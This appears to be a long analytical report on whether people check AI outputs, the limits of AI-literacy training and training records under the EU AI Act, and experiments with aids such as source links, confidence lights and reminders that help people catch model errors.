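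Many people also say that they check AI outputs. When Kelley and colleagues asked an open question about it, 75% of the 890 usable answers described checking at least sometimes, but only 13% described "always" checking. In the survey for *Alignment Debt* (2025), 84.6% said they compared AI outputs with outside sources. Ryser and colleagues cite two studies that found less checking. In a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees relied on models' outputs without checking them, and in an EY survey, fewer than a third of users regularly checked. The wording of the questions may explain much of the gap, since someone who checks one answer in ten can truthfully say that they check sometimes but not regularly.

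### What people do in practice

Studies that record what people do seem to find less checking. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) measured how often people used the references in chatbots' answers. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering over a reference and 12% for clicking one. Participants were mostly satisfied with the answers, even from chatbots whose references were less accurate. Some may have already known the answer, so not clicking isn't always a mistake.

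Even in self-reports, people may say they do little checking when the question is about one particular action. In *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), 52% of respondents said they never or rarely clicked on the sources that their employer's human-resources tool showed with its AI answers.

Paying people for good work doesn't necessarily make them careful. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 Americans to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party, and offered $10 for the most complete plan for each event. Participants could request advice that ChatGPT had written beforehand. The researchers had secretly removed an important step from it, but an on-screen notice said that such systems can make mistakes and suggested checking important information. The removed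 step appeared in 15% of plans written with the advice and 30% of those written without it.

These participants had chosen whether to take the advice, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive either no advice or advice with three steps removed. People who received the advice included 18% of the missing steps, compared with 25% for those who didn't.

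Colombatto and colleagues conclude that people did not check the advice thoroughly, but they inferred this from the plans and didn't watch anyone check. Most people without advice also left the steps out, so the advice accounts for a difference of only about seven percentage points. Using the advice was also a sensible way to pursue the bonus, because it made plans more complete overall. The experiments support the claim that a useful answer can stop people from thinking of what it leaves out better than they support the claim that people ignored a warning.

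### An assistant that is always wrong

People can sense that an assistant is unreliable and still follow its advice, according to experiments published in November 2026. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave psychology students 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability. The students then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, the older OpenAI model GPT-4.5, and could change their answers. The researchers had instructed the model to argue as persuasively as possible for a particular answer, whether true or false. They told students that the advisor might be wrong and asked them to think critically.

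In one experiment, 128 students weren't told which answers were correct until the end. In the fifth conversation, the advisor always disagreed with the student's original answer. It persuaded the student over 90% of the time if it had been right in the first four conversations, and 89% of the time if it had been wrong in all four. Yet the students had noticed some difference in accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how often the advisor had been wrong, they rated the always-wrong advisor 4.0 on average and the always-right one 3.0.

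Each student in that experiment had been unsure about the fifth question, which made it easy to accept the advisor's wrong answer. In a later experiment with 420 students, Jones and colleagues instead chose the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Only some students saw the correct answer after each conversation. The advisor always argued for the wrong answer in the fifth conversation, and the table shows how often students adopted it.

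| | Advisor had been right four times | Advisor had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not see them | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the advisor's record made no statistically significant difference. With feedback, students learned to resist the bad advisor but also to trust the good one. Two-thirds of them then gave up a correct answer on the good advisor's advice, although students had been 95% confident in these answers on average.

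The experiments did not let students look anything up, so they tested judgement rather than verification. A normal chatbot also doesn't try to persuade people of falsehoods. But office workers, like the students who got no feedback, often don't find out whether an answer was right, or find out too late to learn from it.

### Convincing text and missing knowledge

An explanation can make a wrong answer more believable. In the experiment with 420 students, some saw only a one-line message that named a wrong answer as correct. In the final round, 17% of them adopted the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation.

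People may not know which outputs to check, because false ones can read as well as true ones. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found no significant difference in how often people verified a model's right and wrong answers when the system gave no indication of its uncertainty. When the system showed how uncertain it was about the answer as a whole, participants reported searching the internet for 51% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones. People were evidently willing to check more selectively when they had some indication of which answers might be wrong.

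In 11% of the answers that Kelley and colleagues received, people described checking outputs that looked suspicious or contradicted what they already knew. The researchers warn that this habit may lead people to skip the errors that are hardest to spot. The habit also makes checking feel more successful than it is, because someone who investigates only odd-looking answers will find errors in many of them and may conclude that errors usually look odd.

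Subject knowledge can help people detect errors when the text gives no clue. Jones and colleagues' first two experiments each began with a conversation about a question the student felt sure about. An advisor who disagreed persuaded students 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong (a d′ of about 0.8), so students had some ability to tell good advice from bad. On the final questions, which students had been unsure about, the advisor was no less persuasive when it was wrong. The analysis of the first conversation was not planned, but it makes sense that someone who knows some physics is harder to mislead about it.

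People tend to ask for help where they know least. In Colombatto and colleagues' first experiment, participants who were less confident in their planning were more likely to request advice, and they followed it more closely. A lawyer who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar area of law benefits most from a right answer but is also least able to recognise a wrong one. A course on AI can point this out, but it can't teach every area of law a lawyer may ask about.

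### Feeling sure and being right

People can become much more confident after consulting a model without becoming more accurate. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students' average confidence in their answer to the last question rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% afterwards. The share of correct answers went from 51% to 47%, about what guessing would produce. Fernandes and colleagues found that users of an ordinary chatbot also greatly overestimated how many logic problems they had solved.

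In a randomised experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, advice increased people's confidence in the AI. The researchers conclude that it also increased people's confidence in themselves, but average self-confidence after planning did not differ between people with and without advice. Either kind of confidence can discourage checking, since people have little reason to spend time on an answer they already believe.

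General distrust of AI also gives people little reason to reject a particular answer. Suppose an employee remembers an accurate warning that 5% of a model's answers are wrong, but has no sign of which ones. The employee should then think each answer is 95% likely to be right. Accepting every answer is consistent with this belief, and lets through five errors in every hundred answers.

People who know that language models hallucinate often trust them as much as before. In Ryser and colleagues' study, 49% of participants said that hallucinations had not changed how much they trusted the models, while 31% reported a significant loss of trust. Some participants adjusted their trust to the stakes. One trusted the model completely when a mistake would be acceptable, but only 70–80% when the answer had to be correct.

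In the survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of respondents said that high stakes prompted them to double-check. Deciding what to check by its stakes is a reasonable way to save time, but it depends on recognising the stakes in advance. For example, a lawyer may leave a citation unchecked because it looks like a routine detail, and realise that it matters only when an opposing lawyer searches for it.

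### The cost of looking for rare errors

Checking everything can be so expensive that people have good reason not to. In a made-up example, an employee uses 200 outputs a week, 2% of them wrong, and needs three minutes to check each. Checking them all takes ten hours, more than a full working day, and covers four errors. If the employee fails to recognise half of the errors even when checking, each error caught costs five hours. In general:

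time per error caught = time per check ÷ (error rate × share of errors recognised)

If each check takes 3 minutes and catches half of all errors, and 2% of outputs are wrong, catching one error takes an average of 3 ÷ (0.02 × 0.5) = 300 minutes. If 20% of outputs were wrong, it would take 30 minutes, so catching each error takes ten times as long with the more accurate model. Checking everything is still worthwhile when the harm from a missed error would outweigh five hours of work, as it easily can with a false citation in court, but not for most internal emails.

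An employee who compromises by checking 20 randomly chosen outputs a week would spend an hour on this and catch an error about once every five weeks. The chance of catching none in four weeks is about 45%. After such a month, the employee may conclude that checking is pointless, even though about 16 errors will have passed through.

Kelley and colleagues' respondents gave several reasons for not checking AI output. Some used AI only for unimportant things, and others said that checking would defeat the purpose of using it to save time. One had checked at first but became more trusting with experience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took more work, so even a little extra effort can matter. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in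 pathology, notes that research on whether time pressure increases automation bias has produced conflicting results.

Rare errors are also harder to notice. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research in which people monitoring automated systems detected fewer signals as the signals became rarer and the monitoring went on longer. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found a similar effect in a 2005 visual search experiment, in which people looked for tools in pictures resembling baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Wolfe's later work suggests that this happens mainly because people who seldom find a target need more evidence before they report one.

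Reading a report differs from scanning a suitcase because a reader may see a false statement clearly and still think it is true. But someone who has accepted hundreds of correct answers could, in the same way, start to need more evidence before calling one wrong. The students who learned that their advisor had been right four times in a row had good reason to trust it, which made its first wrong answer more likely to mislead them.

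People respond to the errors they see, though perhaps not enough. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 Americans watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five. They then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them $0.50 if it succeeded. Average bids were $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The tool's success rate was 44% lower in the last group than in the first, but bids were only 22% lower. Participants had to write their own prompts when using the tool, so they may have expected a different success rate from the one they saw. They also saw every failure clearly, which chatbot users do not.

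### Can training prevent automation bias?

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals. They also found that simple practice does not overcome complacency, meaning insufficient monitoring of an automated system. Complacency occurs when other tasks compete for people's attention.

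One explanation is that people miss errors because their attention is elsewhere. If so, knowing that a system can fail won't help them notice when it does. Experiments on AI training may then overstate how well courses work, because participants usually do one task at a time, without a ringing phone or a second deadline.

Later findings support the claim that automation bias persists. The trained doctors in Lahore still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. The *International AI Safety Report* finds evidence of automation bias in several kinds of AI-assisted work, but adds that the bias's strength and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

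Some groups show little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. All four had experts do tasks that suited their work, whereas many of the nine had online workers do tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The review suggests that a lack of incentive to examine the recommendations caused much of the bias. The experts also knew more about their subjects, so the comparison can't separate the effects of motivation and knowledge.

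*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with the general public. Cadets were less likely to follow an AI's incorrect advice but no more willing to follow its correct advice. Their training may have helped, but so may the way the army selects cadets, and the study could not separate the two. In both groups, people rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. A course that only increased suspicion could make people reject correct advice even more often.

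None of these later findings contradicts the Berlin evidence that training can make automation bias less common even if it doesn't eliminate it. But that evidence comes from single sessions with a simple diagnostic aid, so it is a poor guide to how long a course would protect someone who uses a chatbot every day.

### Which causes can training remove?

Training can correct false beliefs about how models work. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents never checked AI outputs because they thought AI draws on existing information from across the internet and is therefore reliable. A short explanation could correct this belief. Another fifth of respondents said AI rarely (18%) or never (2%) makes mistakes. If such people wouldn't sign up for a course, requiring one could reach them, although the survey doesn't show whether they would change their behaviour.

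Courses can also make checking quicker. Kelley and colleagues asked people to mark the parts of sample notices they found helpful. People liked reminders to check results much more than statements that AI makes mistakes, and some wanted to know exactly how to check. Suppose a course taught the employee in the made-up example that three of the four weekly errors were in 40 outputs of a particular kind. Checking only those would take two hours and catch 1.5 errors on average, or one every 80 minutes instead of one every five hours.

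It is less certain that training makes people check answers. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to verify an answer with other sources. Chatbot literacy did not predict whether people verified, but more literate people gave more accurate answers when the chatbot was wrong. Literacy may therefore help people recognise errors without making them check more often. The link between literacy and accuracy is a correlation, so the more literate participants may have known more about the subjects of the questions.

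An exercise with feedback can show people how many errors they miss, which may reduce overconfidence for a while, but the feedback stops when they return to work. A general AI course also cannot make false text look different from true text, supply expertise in every subject or give employees more time to check outputs. If these are the main reasons people miss errors, making the course compulsory will extend its benefits to more people, but they will still miss errors for the same reasons.

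An employer can instead require employees to check AI outputs, but employees may interpret that rule in their own way. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said company policy required checking every response, then described using another tool to check the ones that "seem suspect".

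## What do training records prove?

Employers seldom see whether staff check a model's outputs. Most can more easily look up training records, which show who took which course and when. These records can be good evidence that an employer trained its staff, but they are poor evidence that the staff catch more false outputs.

### What should organisations document?

The European Commission requires neither a certificate of AI literacy nor a test of employees' knowledge. It said in 2025 that organisations "can keep an internal record of trainings and/or other guiding initiatives".

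The advice on internal records stayed the same after the July 2026 amendment, according to the Spanish news story *ChatGPT entra en el foco de la normativa europea* in OKdiario.

Germany's Bundesnetzagentur recommends recording the type, content and duration of each AI-literacy measure, and who took part. It says good records can prove compliance with Article 4 at any time. An employer could keep all these records and still not know whether its staff catch model errors, unless it evaluated that as one of its goals.

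### A sample entry

An employer might use a training record to argue that an employee attended a course, that they learned something, that they now work differently, or that fewer errors get through. Each claim needs different evidence. Suppose an accounts clerk who uses a chatbot to summarise supplier contracts takes a one-hour online course. This made-up entry for the clerk contains everything the Bundesnetzagentur suggests recording, plus a quiz score.

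| Entry | What it shows | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "Using AI safely", online video, 60 minutes | The employer provided a course | Whether the course suited the clerk's work |
| Topics: language models, hallucinations, data protection, company policy | The course covered false outputs | Whether the clerk practised checking a summary against a contract |
| Completed on 14 September 2026 | Someone using the clerk's account reached the end | Whether the clerk paid attention, and what they will remember in December |
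| Quiz score: 9 out of 10 | Someone gave nine right answers | What the clerk would have scored before the course |
| Behaviour at work: no entry | Nothing | Whether the clerk opens the contracts to check the summaries |
| Errors getting through: no entry | Nothing | How many wrong summaries the clerk accepts, and how many right ones they reject |

Giving the same quiz before the course would help show whether the clerk had learned anything. The employer could see whether the clerk checks summaries by logging how often the clerk opens a contract after reading its summary. It would have to compare summaries the clerk had approved with the contracts to find errors the clerk had missed. It would also need to compare the clerk with similar staff who hadn't taken the course, in case the chatbot had improved in the meantime.

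Attendance can be well documented while errors still get through, as happened at Sullivan & Cromwell, which tracked who had completed its AI modules.

### Evidence from compulsory security training

Researchers studying phishing, a related field, have compared training records with mistakes at work. Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password, and many employers require annual training about them. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed how 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American healthcare organisation, responded to simulated phishing emails over eight months in 2023.

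Every employee had to complete an annual online security course of videos and quizzes, much of it about phishing and similar tricks. Because people had joined at different times, some had just finished the course when a simulated phishing email arrived, while others had taken it many months before. On average, 83.7% had completed it within the past year, and the rest were overdue.

Earlier studies had found that people do better on security quizzes just after training but lose the gain within months. If the annual course gave similar temporary protection, employees who had taken it recently should have clicked on fewer phishing links. Ho and colleagues found no sign of this. The odds of clicking were 0.2% lower for every additional 30 days since the course (95% confidence interval 0% to 0.4%). This difference was not statistically significant, and a fading benefit would have raised the odds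 over time. Employees who were overdue for the course clicked about as often as those who had finished it within the past month.

This comparison was not randomised, and every group had taken the course at some point, so it can't rule out a benefit that lasts for years. But it shows that an up-to-date training record didn't help predict who would click.

The organisation also ran a randomised trial of short lessons. It divided employees into five groups of roughly 3,950. In four of them, anyone who clicked on a simulated phishing link saw a lesson. The lesson was either a page to read or an interactive exercise, and its content was either general or about the email containing the link. In the fifth group, people who clicked saw only an error message.

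Averaged across the ten emails, about 12% of employees in the groups with lessons clicked, compared with about 14% in the group without, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The trained groups' odds of clicking were 9.5% lower (95% confidence interval 5% to 14%), so the lessons probably helped a little. The choice of email made a much bigger difference. Under 2% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. An employer that sent the vacation email before a course and the password email afterwards could easily mistake the drop in clicks for an effect of the course.

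More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees formally completed only 24% of them. Those who had completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking again than people in the same groups who had not. The lesson may have helped, or the people who finished it may already have been less likely to click.

For pages that people only had to read, each additional page completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking on a later email. People received a lesson only after clicking, so those who had completed several had also fallen for several emails. The researchers adjusted for earlier clicks but could not rule out other differences between these people and their colleagues. Still, an employer that used the number of completed pages to measure skill could have overrated some of the employees who were most easily fooled.

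Other workplace trials of phishing training have had disappointing results. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month study of 14,000 employees by Lain and colleagues, in which people who received lessons clicked more often than those who did not. In a smaller 2024 study, Lain's group found that lessons helped a little, but no more than emails warning of the consequences of failing again. According to Ho and colleagues, that study also suggests that neither requiring training nor rewarding people for it makes it more effective. This is some of the most direct evidence about the effect of making training mandatory, although it concerns phishing and not AI.

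### How far does the comparison with phishing go?

Employees have to notice phishing emails and false model outputs while busy with something else, and most of the emails and outputs they see are harmless. For both problems, an employer can buy a standard online course and record who has finished it.

Many laboratory studies of phishing training found large benefits, but their participants were volunteers who sometimes spent 15 minutes on a lesson. Employees who could close the training page often did so at once. Most experiments on AI training also rely on volunteers, so they too may overstate what a course does for ordinary staff.

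False model outputs are in some ways harder to catch than phishing emails. A phishing email may have a strange sender address or link, which someone can learn to recognise without knowing anything about the email's subject. A wrong sentence in a contract summary may contain no such clue. Someone who recognises a phishing email can also just delete it, whereas an accounts clerk who finds an error in a summary still needs a correct one.

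Other differences could make AI training more useful than phishing training. Attackers can change their phishing emails when people learn to recognise them, but a model doesn't adapt its mistakes to get past a company's training, so a course may be able to teach staff where that model tends to go wrong. Staff could also learn more from practising on model outputs for an hour than from glancing at a web page for ten seconds.

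The phishing study counted clicks on fake emails but not how often people ignored real ones. Trained employees may therefore have become better at telling the two apart (a higher d′) or just more suspicious of every email (a lower c). A study of false model outputs should also measure how often people reject correct ones.

For these reasons, the 1.7-point difference is a poor estimate of what AI-literacy training would achieve. The study is more useful as a warning not to treat completed training as evidence of skill.

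### Why keep attendance records?

Attendance records help an employer show that it met its duty of care when someone has been harmed. In May 2025, the law firm Ropes & Gray reported that a commissioner of the Irish regulator expected authorities to treat poor AI literacy as a mitigating or aggravating factor in wider cases under the AI Act, rather than pursue it separately.

In such a case, it may matter a great deal whether the employer told a particular person about a risk, and attendance records can help show whether it did. For example, a signed acknowledgement of Gordon Rees's AI policy would have given the judge better evidence of what Cassie Preston knew before she filed false citations.

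Records can also help an employer improve its training. Ho and colleagues could test the annual security course only because UC San Diego Health had recorded when each employee completed it. A company that kept similar records for an AI course could compare them with the errors it later found in people's work. It might learn that one version of the course worked better than another, or that no version made a difference.

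Employers risk treating a full list of names as the goal. Ropes & Gray advises that AI literacy should be more than "tick-box compliance" and warns against adopting an off-the-shelf course without considering whether it suits the organisation. Ho and colleagues note that people may find ways to get through mandatory training without engaging with the material.

A training record can also make it easier to blame an employee for a problem that the employer created. Suppose the accounts clerk has completed a course that tells staff to verify everything, but has 200 summaries to approve each week and no time to open the contracts. When a wrong summary gets through, the employer can point to the course and say the clerk ignored it. The employer should therefore also record how much time it gave the clerk for checking, because nobody can tell from the training record alone whether the clerk could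 have followed the instruction.

### Interface's three tiers

Velasco and colleagues, in their August 2026 brief for Interface, propose matching the training record to how the person uses AI. An organisation would list its AI systems and their users, assign each user to one of three tiers, train them, record what it did and why, and review the process when systems or roles change.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | What the organisation records |
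|---|---|---|
| Baseline | All staff, contractors and service providers | Awareness training or a similar measure |
| Operational | People whose jobs require them to use AI | Training on the particular system, and a written explanation of how it fits their role and its risks |
| Oversight | People who operate or oversee high-risk systems | An assessment of their competence and their assigned oversight role, reviewed at least once a year or when the system changes |

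The written explanation would improve on the clerk's entry, because the employer would have to say why a general video was suitable for someone who summarises contracts. But only the top tier requires evidence of what a person can do. A lawyer who drafts court filings with a chatbot would normally belong to the middle tier, where the employer must teach people to verify outputs but doesn't have to test whether they can. Sullivan & Cromwell might have met this standard by adding a page of explanation to its completion records.

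Velasco and colleagues recognise that completion records can show only that training took place. They suggest that organisations add assessments, in proportion to the risk, as evidence of whether understanding has improved. An employer would still need to find out whether people who understand the risks check their work.

### Should AI literacy come with a certificate?

A certificate could help workers show a new employer what they can do, and help small companies choose between courses. Velasco and colleagues share these aims but argue that Europe should first develop a valid way to measure AI literacy. Existing scales were designed for students or the general public. Velasco and colleagues warn that a certificate awarded now would formalise box-ticking and make untested courses look rigorous. They want governments to work with industry, training providers and researchers to commission a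 better measure.

Their argument is particularly strong for error detection, because there is little evidence that self-ratings or knowledge tests predict it. An employer who relied on a certificate based on either might supervise its holder less, even if the holder was no better than their colleagues at finding errors.

Without waiting for such a measure, the European Commission announced a school certificate in AI literacy for 15-year-olds in November 2026, according to Euronews' *EU plans to deliver 'AI literacy' certificates to students* (2026). The pilot is due in the 2027–28 school year, but the Commission has not yet decided which countries will take part or how the assessment will work, according to iPaideia's *ΑI και σχολεία*, a Greek education news story. Roxana Mînzatu, an executive vice-president of the Commission, said that pupils might have to identify a mistake in an AI-generated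 answer and explain how they checked the information, according to Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană a lansat pachetul privind educația și competențele*, a Romanian news story.

Such a task would reveal more about detection than the clerk's quiz, because pupils would have to find an error and explain how they checked it. But pupils who already know that an answer contains an error don't have to suspect one. Examiners could instead give them several answers, some correct, without saying how many are wrong. They would also see which pupils reject correct answers.

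### A record of errors caught

An employer could keep a similar record by testing staff on outputs with planted errors. In a made-up example, a company randomly selects 200 employees to take a course now and 200 to take it later. Everyone judges 20 contract summaries before the course and another 20 three months after it. Five summaries in each set contain a planted error.

| | Took the course | Still waiting |
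|---|---|---|
| Wrong summaries rejected, before | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 460 of 1,000 (46%) |
| Wrong summaries rejected, after | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 490 of 1,000 (49%) |
| Right summaries rejected, before | 300 of 3,000 (10%) | 300 of 3,000 (10%) |
| Right summaries rejected, after | 330 of 3,000 (11%) | 300 of 3,000 (10%) |

The trained group's detection rate rose by 15 percentage points and the waiting group's by 3, so the company can attribute a gain of about 12 points to the course. The margin of error is about 6 points either way, assuming each decision is independent. Trained staff rejected hardly any more of the correct summaries, so greater suspicion alone can't explain the gain.

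The company should give half of each group one set of summaries first and the other half the other set first. Otherwise, if the second set were easier, both groups would seem to have improved. The company should also record which model wrote the summaries, since a later model may make different mistakes.

The test takes more staff time than the course. At three minutes per summary, each round takes an hour, so two rounds for 400 people take 800 hours. The first group's one-hour course takes 200 hours in total. Someone also has to write convincing errors and confirm that the other summaries are correct. A company with 10,000 employees could test only these 400 and use the result to decide whether to give everyone the course, which would take 10,000 hours. A company with 20 employees cannot run the same test and would do better to use results from elsewhere.

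Scores from these tests could also harm the employees who take them. A manager might use a low score to deny someone a promotion, although five seeded errors are far too few to judge one person. An employee who catches 60% of such errors on average has about a 9% chance of catching at most one of the five. If scores affected people's careers, staff might also reject every doubtful summary in the test and then accept them again at work.

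An employer that uses a model to grade how well staff check another model could face stricter rules than Article 4 of the AI Act. Systems that monitor or evaluate employees' performance may count as high-risk under the Act, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026).

Group results avoid much of this problem. UC San Diego Health assured staff that their phishing results would not affect their employment, and the outside researchers used data that did not identify anyone. An employer could show each person their own score and the errors they missed, and keep only the totals for groups large enough that no one can be identified.

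## What helps trained people catch more errors?

Employees who have taken a course may still miss many errors when their employer tests them. The employer could add more training, change what employees see alongside a model's answer, or change what they have to do before using it. A course gives people general knowledge in advance, such as that models invent citations. An on-screen aid can flag a particular citation as doubtful, or link to the cited page so that checking it takes one minute instead of three.

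### Traffic lights for trained doctors

In 2026, Qazi and colleagues tested two aids for judging AI advice with 72 doctors who already had AI training. In their earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, training had not fully protected doctors from errors in such advice. In the new trial, doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One randomly chosen group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and a rating of the advice on each case, shown as a number and a red, orange or green light.

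Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the cues probably helped, though the benefit could be very small or quite large. The score averages all six cases, including three with flawed advice. If the cues helped only in those three, the gain there was about 15 points, but a green light may also have helped doctors accept good advice.

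The score measures doctors' finished work, not whether they noticed ChatGPT's errors. According to the marking scheme on the trial-tracking site Syfrah (2026), the best first-choice diagnosis earns 18 points, and each plausible diagnosis on the doctor's list earns one. A doctor could therefore score well without opening ChatGPT's advice.

In their registered plan, Qazi and colleagues proposed to rate each piece of advice by averaging confidence estimates from three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1), because a single model's estimate may be inaccurate. The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was at least that high but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT had scored 85% on the benchmarks and the three estimates were 95%, 80% and 65%, the average would be 80% and the light would be red.

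The trial can't show which cue helped, because the doctors in the aided group saw both. The light varied from case to case, so it could help doctors decide which advice to doubt, while the benchmark figure was the same for every case and could only make them more or less suspicious in general. Adding two groups, one with only the benchmark figure and one with only the light, would separate the effects.

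### When the rating is wrong

A wrong rating can lead a doctor to accept bad advice if the light is green or orange, or to reject good advice if it is red. In a made-up example, 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the light is red for 40 of those and for 95 of the 950 right ones. A doctor who checks only the red cases has 135 to check instead of 1,000, but does not examine the other ten errors. A doctor who rejects every red recommendation without checking avoids 40 bad ones but also loses 95 good ones.

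The trial may have made the rating look more reliable than it would be in a clinic. The researchers planted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was rating some advice it might never have given. When a model rates its own mistake, it may express as much confidence in it as in correct advice. Other models trained on similar material may share the mistake, in which case averaging their ratings would not reveal it.

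### Sources and contradictions

Most experiments on simpler aids used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have replaced. The percentages from these experiments are out of date, but the differences between groups can still show how people respond to an aid.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 American adults eight two-choice factual questions that most people get wrong. The researchers used GPT-4o to prepare answers, half of them wrong, and presented them as coming from a fictitious model called Theta. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. The last two columns of the table are estimates from the published averages.

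| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Discrimination, d′ | Response threshold, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 32.8% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Sources | 68.2% | 26.6% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 20.1% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

A negative d′ means people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, which is unsurprising because the questions were so misleading. Sources reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Explanations reduced under-reliance but increased over-reliance, mainly because they made people more willing to accept any answer.

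People opened a source for only 26% of the answers that included sources, and 189 of the 308 people never opened one. People who opened a source accepted wrong answers 63% of the time, compared with 76% for those who didn't. The researchers did not assign people to open sources, so those who did may already have been more careful.

Sources can also influence people who don't read them. Some participants said links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers for lacking them. That was a poor reason in this experiment, since right and wrong answers had links equally often. The sources were real and relevant, and Kim and colleagues warn that fake or useless ones might make matters worse by making an answer look trustworthy.

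A contradiction within an answer can also alert people to an error. One of Theta's wrong answers was that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but its explanation included the figures 213 million out of 430 million, about half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83% of those with consistent explanations. However, only three questions had such contradictions, and those questions may have been easier. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment didn't test whether contradictions also lead people to reject right answers.

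### Disclaimers, highlighting and missing answers

Bo and colleagues compared three other aids in their experiment with 400 people. One was a reminder under every answer to verify the information. Another highlighted words for which GPT-4o's uncertainty was high. The third left out the final answer, so people had to work it out from the model's reasoning. The table covers the law school admission questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the model's. Again, d′ and c are estimates from the published rates.

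| Aid | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Discrimination, d′ | Response threshold, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 34% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Reminder to verify | 44% | 29% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Highlighted words | 38% | 48% | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| No final answer | 37% | 42% | 0.53 | −0.06 |

Highlighting and leaving out the answer both significantly reduced over-reliance, but under-reliance seems to have risen with both, though not statistically significantly. The reminder was the only aid with lower rates of both mistakes. It was the same for every answer, so people couldn't use it to identify the wrong ones, and any real improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones must have come from reading more carefully. The improvement could also be chance, because the researchers made many comparisons and found no clear improvement when people estimated the number of beans in a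 jar.

In the bean task, leaving out the last step of the model's calculation reduced over-reliance from 85% to 57% but raised under-reliance from 9% to 33%. These figures count any move towards the model's estimate as reliance. Some people may have ignored good advice because they didn't want to finish the calculation.

Highlighting may have failed to improve discrimination because it marked uncertainty about wording rather than about facts. Bo and colleagues used the strongest colour for words to which GPT-4o had given a probability below about 37%. A model can give "big" a low probability in a true sentence because "large" would also fit, yet give a false date a high probability. The researchers told participants that the colours meant uncertainty, but not how they had measured it.

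### Questions that people must answer first

Employers can also make people answer questions about a model's work before they use it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people in Britain and the United States, who reviewed five drafts by GPT-4o, including an analysis of product reviews. Each draft came with the plan the model had followed, and three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft.

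One group had to identify what the model had assumed in at least one step of its plan. Another had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then wrote feedback on the draft, and the researchers recorded whether each person identified the error or correctly said there was none.

People who answered the questions about assumptions had the lowest rates of both over-reliance and under-reliance. However, their over-reliance was significantly lower only than that of people who answered the what-if questions, who did worst, and not than that of people who got no questions. No difference in under-reliance was statistically significant.

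A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, gives the opposite result. It estimates that 33% of judgements were accurate in the assumptions group, compared with 52% in the group without questions. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless describe the two analyses as consistent. The second analysis also reverses which tasks were harder, so they may have swapped the codes for accurate and inaccurate judgements in it. If so, the questions about assumptions helped. Employers can't rely on either result until someone resolves the contradiction.

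Interviews with another 12 people suggest that such questions could help by getting people to read what they had skipped or skimmed. Several went back to the plan or the original documents to answer. But people can be poor judges of which questions help. The group that answered both kinds gave its questions the highest helpfulness ratings, but its over-reliance was not significantly lower than any other group's.

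### Rules that don't depend on suspicion

A workplace rule, such as opening every cited source, can require people to check outputs even when they don't suspect an error. In the earlier made-up example, the worker caught only 20% of false outputs because most went unchecked. If the worker always followed such a rule, this would rise to 80%, the worker's success rate when checking.

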